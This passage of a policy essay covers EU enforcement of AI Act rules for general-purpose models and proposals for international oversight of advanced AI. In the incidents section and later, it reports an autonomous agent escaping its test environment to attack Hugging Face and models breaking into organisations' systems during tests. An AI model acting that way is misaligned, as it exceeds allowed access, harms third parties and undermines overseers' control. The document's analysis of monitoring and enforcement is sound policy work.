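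Outside experts can make an authority less dependent on what the firm tells it, but in a small industry most of them have worked for one of the firms or hope to. An authority can at least choose and pay them itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did with the pollution auditors. It also has to control what its own staff share with companies. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the Seabed Authority had given executives connected to The Metals Company data about valuable areas that it was supposed to set aside for developing countries. The Authority denied any impropriety.

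Employees often know about a violation long before an inspector could find it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees had exposed 17 percent of them and the securities regulator 7 percent. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees had exposed 41 percent. An authority that collects no fines would find such rewards hard to finance. It can still offer a confidential channel and legal protection, which matter more when an employee who loses a job has only two or three other firms to apply to. The Seabed Authority's Council discussed a general policy on whistleblowing in July 2026.

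Publishing decisions lets outsiders judge the authority as well as the firm. INPO keeps its reactor evaluations confidential to encourage frankness, but an authority can protect interviews and trade secrets and still publish its decisions with reasons. It should also publish its reasons when it closes a case without action, because a captured authority is more likely to overlook violations than to invent them, and the firm it has spared won't complain.

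## How the European Commission enforces its code for general-purpose AI

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce EU rules on the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It can use nearly every measure from an information request to a fine, but prefers to settle problems by talking. Several of these companies had recently lost control of their models during tests, so the Commission had to decide immediately how patient to be.

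### Duties in the Act, methods in the Code

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each provider must document how it developed the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations.

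Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. Providers must test these models for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The AI Act gives few details on how providers should meet their obligations. The Code of Practice supplies them in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

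A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and what it will do before a model exceeds that level. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. The company then tests each new model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends a report with the results and its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. If something goes wrong later, the company must send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

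Under the code, each company chooses its own limit on acceptable risk, as Responsible Care's members chose their own goals. But those members only assessed themselves, while the AI Office receives each company's reasoning and can test its model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

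Meta and xAI must still comply with the duties covered by the chapters they rejected, and must demonstrate their compliance by other means. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. It has to work out non-signatories' methods for itself, and the Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that these companies may receive more requests for information and access.

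The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify whether these commitments lower the fine. A company that tried to keep them will presumably pay less, but a broken commitment could be evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

xAI's choice suggests that, for at least one developer, the costly promises were not the ones about safety. A developer that describes its training data gives authors and publishers material for lawsuits, and the gain from staying silent, g, includes the damages it may avoid.

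### From dialogue to recall

Four articles of the AI Act give the Commission its powers over model providers: Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines.

The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the company about its testing and safeguards. It can hold one before requesting information, access to a model, or a corrective measure. The dialogue is always optional for the Office, so a company can't insist on one to gain time.

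Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

If a company's answers to an information request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can skip the request when investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, can give evaluators as much access as the company's own staff have. They can ask for the source code, the model weights and the computers that run the model. They can also have the company switch off any logs of what they do, which makes it harder for the company to prepare the model for the next test.

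Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so these are corrective orders in all but name:

- **Compliance with the basic duties**, such as documentation and copyright. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate the model first.
- **Mitigation of a systemic risk.** An evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk in the EU.
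- **Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.** The only stated condition is that the measure is necessary and appropriate.

Read literally, the law would let the Commission ask for a recall without evaluating the model, but would require an evaluation before it could ask for a better safeguard. A court would probably still expect good evidence before accepting a recall. In practice, the Commission takes longer to order safety improvements than missing paperwork, because it has to test the model before ordering the improvements.

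A company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If it proposes safeguards against a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Sellafield case ended in a similar way. The procedural rules allow the Commission to reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or gave false information.

The rules also let the Commission act before opening formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and a breach looks likely at first sight, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This is the fastest of its strong measures, but it may be the easiest to challenge. The power appears in the Commission's own procedural regulation and not in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the Act doesn't contain.

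### The largest fine and the gain from an early release

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

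A company may gain that much by releasing a model early. In a hypothetical example, a company with this turnover skips some safety tests and earns an extra €250 million after costs for each month it gains on its competitors. The table shows how likely discovery must be to deter the company if it keeps the gain and has nothing else to lose.

| Head start | Gain | Chance needed with the largest fine (€600 million) | Chance needed with half that fine |
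|---|---|---|---|
| One month | €250 million | 42% | 83% |
| Two months | €500 million | 83% | No chance is high enough |
| Three months | €750 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a first offence, since it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. In July 2026 it fined Google far less than the Digital Markets Act allowed.

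The maximum fine is also low for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If turnover has tripled since then, a cap of 3 percent amounts to only 1 percent of current turnover.

Withdrawing the model could make up for part of this. Suppose the company in the example gains two months by skipping the tests, and the Commission, if it discovers this, has the model withdrawn after the first month. If the company lost the whole second month's gain, the required chance of discovery would drop from 83 to 59 percent. But the Commission can withdraw the model only from the EU market. If a fifth of the gain comes from that market, the required chance drops only to 77 percent. The company may lose more than this if European customers move to a rival and stay.

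Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but, unlike the rules for the European Central Bank, sets no rate for them. The main financial threat to a company that keeps a faulty model on sale is therefore a single fine at the end of the proceedings. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. By the end of this process, it may have replaced the model with a newer one.

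### A year without penalties

The duties in the Act began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for another year. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to spend that year helping providers comply, especially those that had signed the Code. The year is a useful test of non-punitive enforcement because the rules were binding but the Commission could do little more than talk to providers.

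The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. The AI Office received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how the providers assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission hasn't published what the providers changed as a result, so outsiders can't judge how much the dialogues achieved.

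The training data summaries are easier to judge, because providers have to publish them. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official had complained that larger providers hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. By late August, many developers had published only a brief summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

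This is a poor result for cooperation without penalties. The rule was clear enough, since the Commission had supplied a template, and the largest companies in the industry can't plausibly claim to lack the staff to fill it in. The managerial school's usual explanations therefore account for little of the delay. Fear of copyright lawsuits explains it better, but the companies also knew exactly when the penalties would start, so some may have waited until they had to comply. An authority that could never fine them might have got even less compliance, or might have had to find other ways to persuade them earlier.

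### The first information requests

The powers took effect during a series of incidents. In mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the Commission was in close contact with both companies about the incidents.

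The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect, most likely on Monday 24 August, and confirmed them on 1 September. Mätzler gives the 24 August date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, and his date fits a statement to Euractiv by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which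 The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been talking closely to them.

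The other set, on copyright, went to companies that hadn't published the training data summary or hadn't answered informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq put their number at more than 30, but that is probably the total for both sets, since Virkkunen said in a later interview in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

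The copyright requests came close to Harrington's idea of watching known offenders more closely. Companies that had ignored informal questions received formal requests, while some that had cooperated did not. This rewards cooperation without burdening the Commission, as long as "close dialogue" means that a company has answered the questions.

### What a "simple" request requires

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. It has to reply only if the Commission adopts a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction between simple requests and formal decisions for one group of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

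The Act's text is stricter for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, which does not distinguish simple requests from decisions, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 makes failure to comply with such a request a ground for a fine. On this reading, a provider must answer even a simple request.

According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and only then does the company risk a fine for not replying. The wording of Article 91 gives this some support, because a request has to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information but not the fine for failing to reply. In practice, a company that ignores a "simple" request probably gets one more warning, though a provider would be unwise to rely on this difference in wording.

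Arab 48 reported that by 11 October 2026 the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. It hasn't published them. A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Up to early December, the Commission seems not to have announced any formal model evaluation, request for measures or fine under these powers. Some dialogues may have led to changes that neither side has made public.

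The Commission did use publicity. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. It is unclear how seriously the companies took the threat, since a limit on one risky feature would have been more believable than a recall.

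### The argument over early penalties

The Commission describes its dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when they prove insufficient. This escalation resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In its FAQ, the Commission presents one important aspect of enforcement as staying the same in August 2026.

Some researchers and campaigners want penalties much sooner. They can argue that the companies have already had a year of persuasion, and that everyone learns from a regulator's first cases what it will tolerate. The study of American paper mills, where one fine made other mills more careful, supports the second point. A developer may also replace its main model within months, so a regulator that spends a year on dialogue may end up correcting a product nobody uses any more.

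There are also good arguments for waiting to impose fines. The science of testing these models is young, and a company that chose a reasonable method shouldn't be fined because the AI Office would have chosen another. If the Commission lost its first case in court, other companies would be less afraid of the second. Fines could also discourage honest reporting. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, and if the Commission punishes the first company that sends such a report, the next company may report later and disclose less.

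The two sides of this argument partly have different breaches in mind. A missing training data summary is easy to prove, and fining a company for it wouldn't discourage honest reporting, because the company hasn't reported anything. An early fine would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, and its engineers could still discuss test methods with the same companies. The fine would have to be significant compared with the cost of the lawsuits the company hopes to avoid, or the company would pay it and keep the data secret.

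Many firms and governments object to the rules themselves. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. Mistral still signed the Code, as did Google, which warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June, and the American government has threatened tariffs over the EU's enforcement of its digital rules in general.

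According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on schedule. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The complaint about burden is stronger for small companies than for the developers of the most advanced models. A start-up may struggle to pay for outside evaluators, but the tests are a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computers. Delay hurts a large developer more than the expense does, though how much depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. If the Commission holds all of them to the same tests, none falls far behind the others in Europe, though a developer that stays out of the EU can still move ahead elsewhere.

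Virkkunen sees this competition as the reason for the rules. She told TVN24 that it has become so intense that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggests that some of the industry's warnings about its own technology may be marketing, but adds that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. In practice, the AI Office has to find out which models are dangerous without relying on press releases.

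### Staff, access and outside experts

Before the powers took effect, the AI Office had about 140 staff, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 worked on safety, the office would have 78 safety staff for the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, or about eight per company.

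That compares well even with INPO, whose larger teams only visit each plant from time to time. However, the AI Office's staff also have to write guidelines, read incident reports and deal with companies that haven't received any questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about twice as many as 78.

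The number of staff may matter less than their skills. Virkkunen concedes that evaluating the models takes expertise and time, and is getting harder as they become more advanced. People who can do it well can usually earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Even a skilled evaluator who finds no dangerous behaviour in a model can't be sure whether the model is safe or the test was too easy.

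Formal access to AI models has improved a great deal. Before August, outsiders needed a company's consent. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but could have refused. The Commission can now demand access, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate a model before release, early enough to remove any advantage a company would gain by skipping a test.

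The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This is difficult because the environments would have to contain models similar to OpenAI's agent, which escaped from an environment OpenAI had built to contain it. They would also have to protect any stored model weights from theft. Testing on the provider's own computers avoids the need to store weights elsewhere, but then the evaluators depend on the provider to set up the equipment honestly.

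A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and it can issue an alert that leads to an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a new call for candidates, which saves time in an emergency. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler. These evaluations are more like the successful experiment in Gujarat than ordinary auditing, because the Commission rather than the provider chooses the evaluators.

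The procedural rules also require the Commission to check experts for conflicts of interest before appointing them. It must look at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. A year is short in such a small field. An expert who worked for a developer two years ago, or hopes to work for one next year, could pass. A longer review period would exclude many of the people who understand the models best, so publishing the experts' declarations of interest might be a better safeguard.

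Employees and customers of model providers can tell the AI Office about problems its own staff miss. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints against its provider. These companies will soon notice if the documentation is missing or wrong. They are much less likely to know if the provider skipped a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, so the AI Office depends more on the provider's employees for information about the most serious risks.

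Some of the most dangerous activity may take place before a model is for sale. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the AI Office can ask a developer how it tests and secures its models. But if a developer refuses to change how it runs tests in California, the Commission can only fine it or restrict what it sells in Europe. A recall would remove the model from the European market but would not stop the developer from testing it in California.

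## Proposals for an international authority over advanced AI

Only an authority with worldwide reach could stop a developer from training or testing a dangerous model anywhere, and nobody had created one by December 2026. The table compares four designs for such an authority with two smaller arrangements that began in 2026.

| Design | Who is inspected | Who issues findings | What follows a bad finding | Who can refuse |
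|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Developers and data centres | The agency | Loss of access to advanced chips | States, if they can do without the chips |
| Certification of countries | National regulators | An international organisation | Other countries restrict trade | States, if they can bear the restrictions |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Undecided | The organisation, perhaps with industry groups | Undecided | States |
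| Treaty limiting training | Owners of chips, and some researchers | A joint technical body | Sanctions, and in extreme cases force | In theory states, but holdouts face the same measures |
| Evaluators inside companies | Developers that invite them | The evaluators | Publication | The developer |
| US-China dialogue | Nobody | Each government reports its own incidents | Not announced | Either government |

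### Inspecting companies

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders published a short statement, *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the most advanced AI to need something like the IAEA eventually. This international authority would inspect every project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of systems that didn't meet its standards. They didn't explain how it would get these powers or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They suggested that companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the future rules in the meantime.

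Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies notify their government before each very large training run. A company might later have to argue that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear plant must, and national regulators would judge the argument. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that governments and companies follow them, and help other countries use AI. This help would give countries without their own AI developers a reason to join.

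The agency would begin with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would add remote monitoring later and send inspectors to data centres last. In one remote method, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running an undeclared training job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

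Belfield would back up the rules by restricting access to chips. A government could stop a company that breaks the rules from stockpiling advanced chips, and a second treaty would bar exports of these chips to any country without a certified system of regulation. The agency could then issue findings without fining anyone, because the exporting countries would apply the pressure. This would give the United States, where companies design most of these chips, leverage over almost every other country. Few countries have similar leverage over the United States, apart from Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for manufacturing them.

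### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adequate rules and a regulator able to enforce them, and that regulator would deal with the developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified country or to sell it AI chips.

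Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries can bar airlines from countries that do badly. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat transactions with them more cautiously.

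Governments may find certification easier to accept than direct inspection, since no foreign inspector has to enter a company. But the organisation would depend on a national regulator that may be protecting the country's one important developer. Belfield sees the two designs as ends of a spectrum, so an agency could audit regulators and still inspect some data centres itself.

The threat of trade restrictions is most credible against a small country. If the organisation withdrew its certificate from the United States, the other members would have to give up a large share of American goods and services, and they would probably prefer to overlook the violation.

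### Limiting the size of training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train more powerful ones.

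The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s at a declared and monitored site. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so someone cheating with a small, unregistered cluster would make little progress. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need seven hours, so monitors there would have to notice a violation almost at once.

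Better training methods would let a smaller cluster achieve more, so the draft also bans some research. Policing research is much more intrusive than counting chips, because the evidence may be a few pages of a researcher's notes.

MIRI's proposed treaty would require by far the largest change in behaviour and, as the enforcement school would expect, carries the heaviest threats. The threats range from trade sanctions to, in extreme cases, sabotage or military force. They also apply to countries outside the coalition. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

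### Dividing the work

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides eight functions, ranging from safety research to control over chips, among four possible institutions. A commission would report on what scientists agree about, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A second body would spread access to AI, and a third would bring researchers together to make it safer. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards and help countries apply them, and might also monitor compliance.

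This division lets the less controversial work begin first but leaves the hardest questions open, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They expect it to be hard to keep standards up to date with the technology, and they don't know what would persuade states to take part. They consider adequate monitoring between rival powers very difficult, though they add that rivals may share an interest in safety.

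The United Nations has taken up only scientific work and discussion. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. In 2024 his advisory body on AI considered an agency with verification and enforcement powers but did not recommend creating one yet. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue between governments, neither of which can inspect companies.

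### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

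The first step progressed quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun receiving such access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legal advice and the design of the models.

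METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

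OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI limits them to agreed questions, models and periods, and to employees it has authorised. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

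Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. He likens a third organisation, Goodfire, to a contractor because it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The fourth, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

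Both companies have accepted more openness than American nuclear operators, whose peer reviews stay secret, but neither has accepted any outside authority over its decisions. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, though according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish its findings. A developer can presumably also dismiss evaluators it invited.

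It is too early to judge the results. Apollo's four-month period can't end before March 2027. On Amodei's second step, the developers don't seem to have announced a common limit on their pace, and agreeing on one among themselves might break competition law.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The third step has begun on a small scale. After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House uses "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides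 also expect to compare methods for testing models before release.

The consultant Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its developers to report serious incidents to their government, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger for an alert. By 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

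Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, TechRadar).

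So far the talks are weaker than the Paris Agreement's committee, which can open a case against a country that files nothing. The talks give nobody power over a developer, but they may still be useful. If an AI agent from one country accidentally shut down a hospital in the other, a quick call could prevent the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack.

### Five developers and one refusal

Suppose an international authority oversees five developers. It can place inspectors in each company, issue warnings and corrective orders, and publish its findings, but it can't fine anyone. The inspectors discover that Company E lets AI agents work on its internal systems and monitors only two thirds of the agents. The authority orders E to monitor them all within 60 days. The work would delay E's next model by two months, and each month is worth €250 million to E, so it would gain €500 million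 by refusing.

The authority has already found the fault, so p is 1 in the compliance condition, and F is zero. E will therefore refuse unless its other losses, R, reach €500 million. The invented figures below show where those losses might come from.

| Who reacts | Loss to E | Cost to whoever reacts |
|---|---|---|
| The other four developers | €20 million | Small |
| Customers | €80 million | The trouble of switching |
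| Cloud company | €300 million a month | €150 million a month |
| Chip supplier | €450 million | Close to zero while other buyers are waiting |
| Home state | €500 million or more | A weaker national champion |

The other four developers have obeyed similar orders and don't want E to get ahead. They can criticise E, stop sharing information about cyberattacks with it and hire away engineers who dislike its refusal to obey. If they organised a boycott, they might break competition law. Their most obvious response is to stop obeying as well, which would reduce E's lead but also end the authority's influence over all five.

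Customers will leave if they fear for their own data, but unmonitored agents mainly endanger strangers, such as the owners of computers the agents might attack. Investors and customers have rarely punished companies for harming strangers, and some customers may even welcome the new model's early release.

Together these two groups cost E €100 million, a fifth of what it gains. Delay costs E €250 million a month, so it would accept a delay of about 12 days to avoid that loss. On its own, the authority can enforce small repairs, such as better record-keeping, but not an order that delays a major model.

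E rents half of its computing power from a cloud company, which could force E to comply by cutting it off for two months. But the cloud company would lose €300 million in rent, while the public would get most of the benefit. If the company owns shares in E, it also wants E to succeed. If it is one of the other four developers, E can claim that a rival is abusing a safety rule. Even if the company does cut E off, the measure fails if another cloud company offers to replace the lost capacity.

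While chips are scarce, the supplier can sell E's next delivery to someone else at almost no cost to itself. Losing the delivery, together with the reactions of peers and customers, would cost E €550 million, enough to make it comply. But the supplier may not want to offend a large customer that could start designing its own chips. The loss would also come slowly, because E can finish the current model on the chips it already has.

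Governments can make suppliers restrict access to computing power. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, so a government can now try to cut off rented computing power as well as chip sales. But the US used this power to hold back a rival country, and it might not use it against an American company that had ignored an international order.

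E's home state has the strongest means of making E comply. It can forbid the release of the new model until E complies, which removes everything E would gain by not complying, or it can sue. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". But a national government that sees E as its best hope against foreign competitors may take E's side and threaten the authority's other members with tariffs.

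The authority could prepare for refusals by having cloud companies write into every contract that they will suspend part of a developer's capacity if the authority reports that it has defied a final order. If all cloud companies did so, the developer couldn't escape the suspension by moving to a competitor, though the companies would probably need their governments' approval under competition law. The authority would still impose no penalty itself, but its report would trigger one, as an IAEA report to the Security Council can. The developer would then contest the report harder, and the authority would need fair hearings and a right of appeal even though it had no power to punish.

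### How far the nuclear comparison goes

IAEA safeguards are separate from reactor safety. Belfield blurs the two when he likens common methods for testing AI models to IAEA safeguards "for assessing nuclear safety". The comparison works well for a country that trains a model in secret. A careless developer like Company E is closer to the operator of an unsafe reactor. The international precedent for reactor safety is WANO, whose peer reviewers can't issue orders.

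Belfield argues that training AI requires chips, buildings and electricity, in answer to critics of the nuclear comparison who object that AI is software and can't be weighed. He expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. The AI chip supply chain is also easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies.

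Inspectors could keep accounts of computing power, as they do for uranium. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator can explain only 69 million, the missing 3 million would be enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is four times MIRI's limit but only 4 percent of the 10²⁶ that several governments have used as a threshold for extra scrutiny. The same accounts could therefore be good enough for a treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ but useless for one that adopted MIRI's. The gap might also have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and stand idle.

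Inspectors can rule out theft of uranium by checking that every kilogram is in place. They can't rule out theft of a finished AI model this way, because a thief can copy it onto a few hard drives and leave the original where it was. Counting chips also doesn't show whether a declared model is dangerous. That requires tests, which are much less reliable than weighing uranium.

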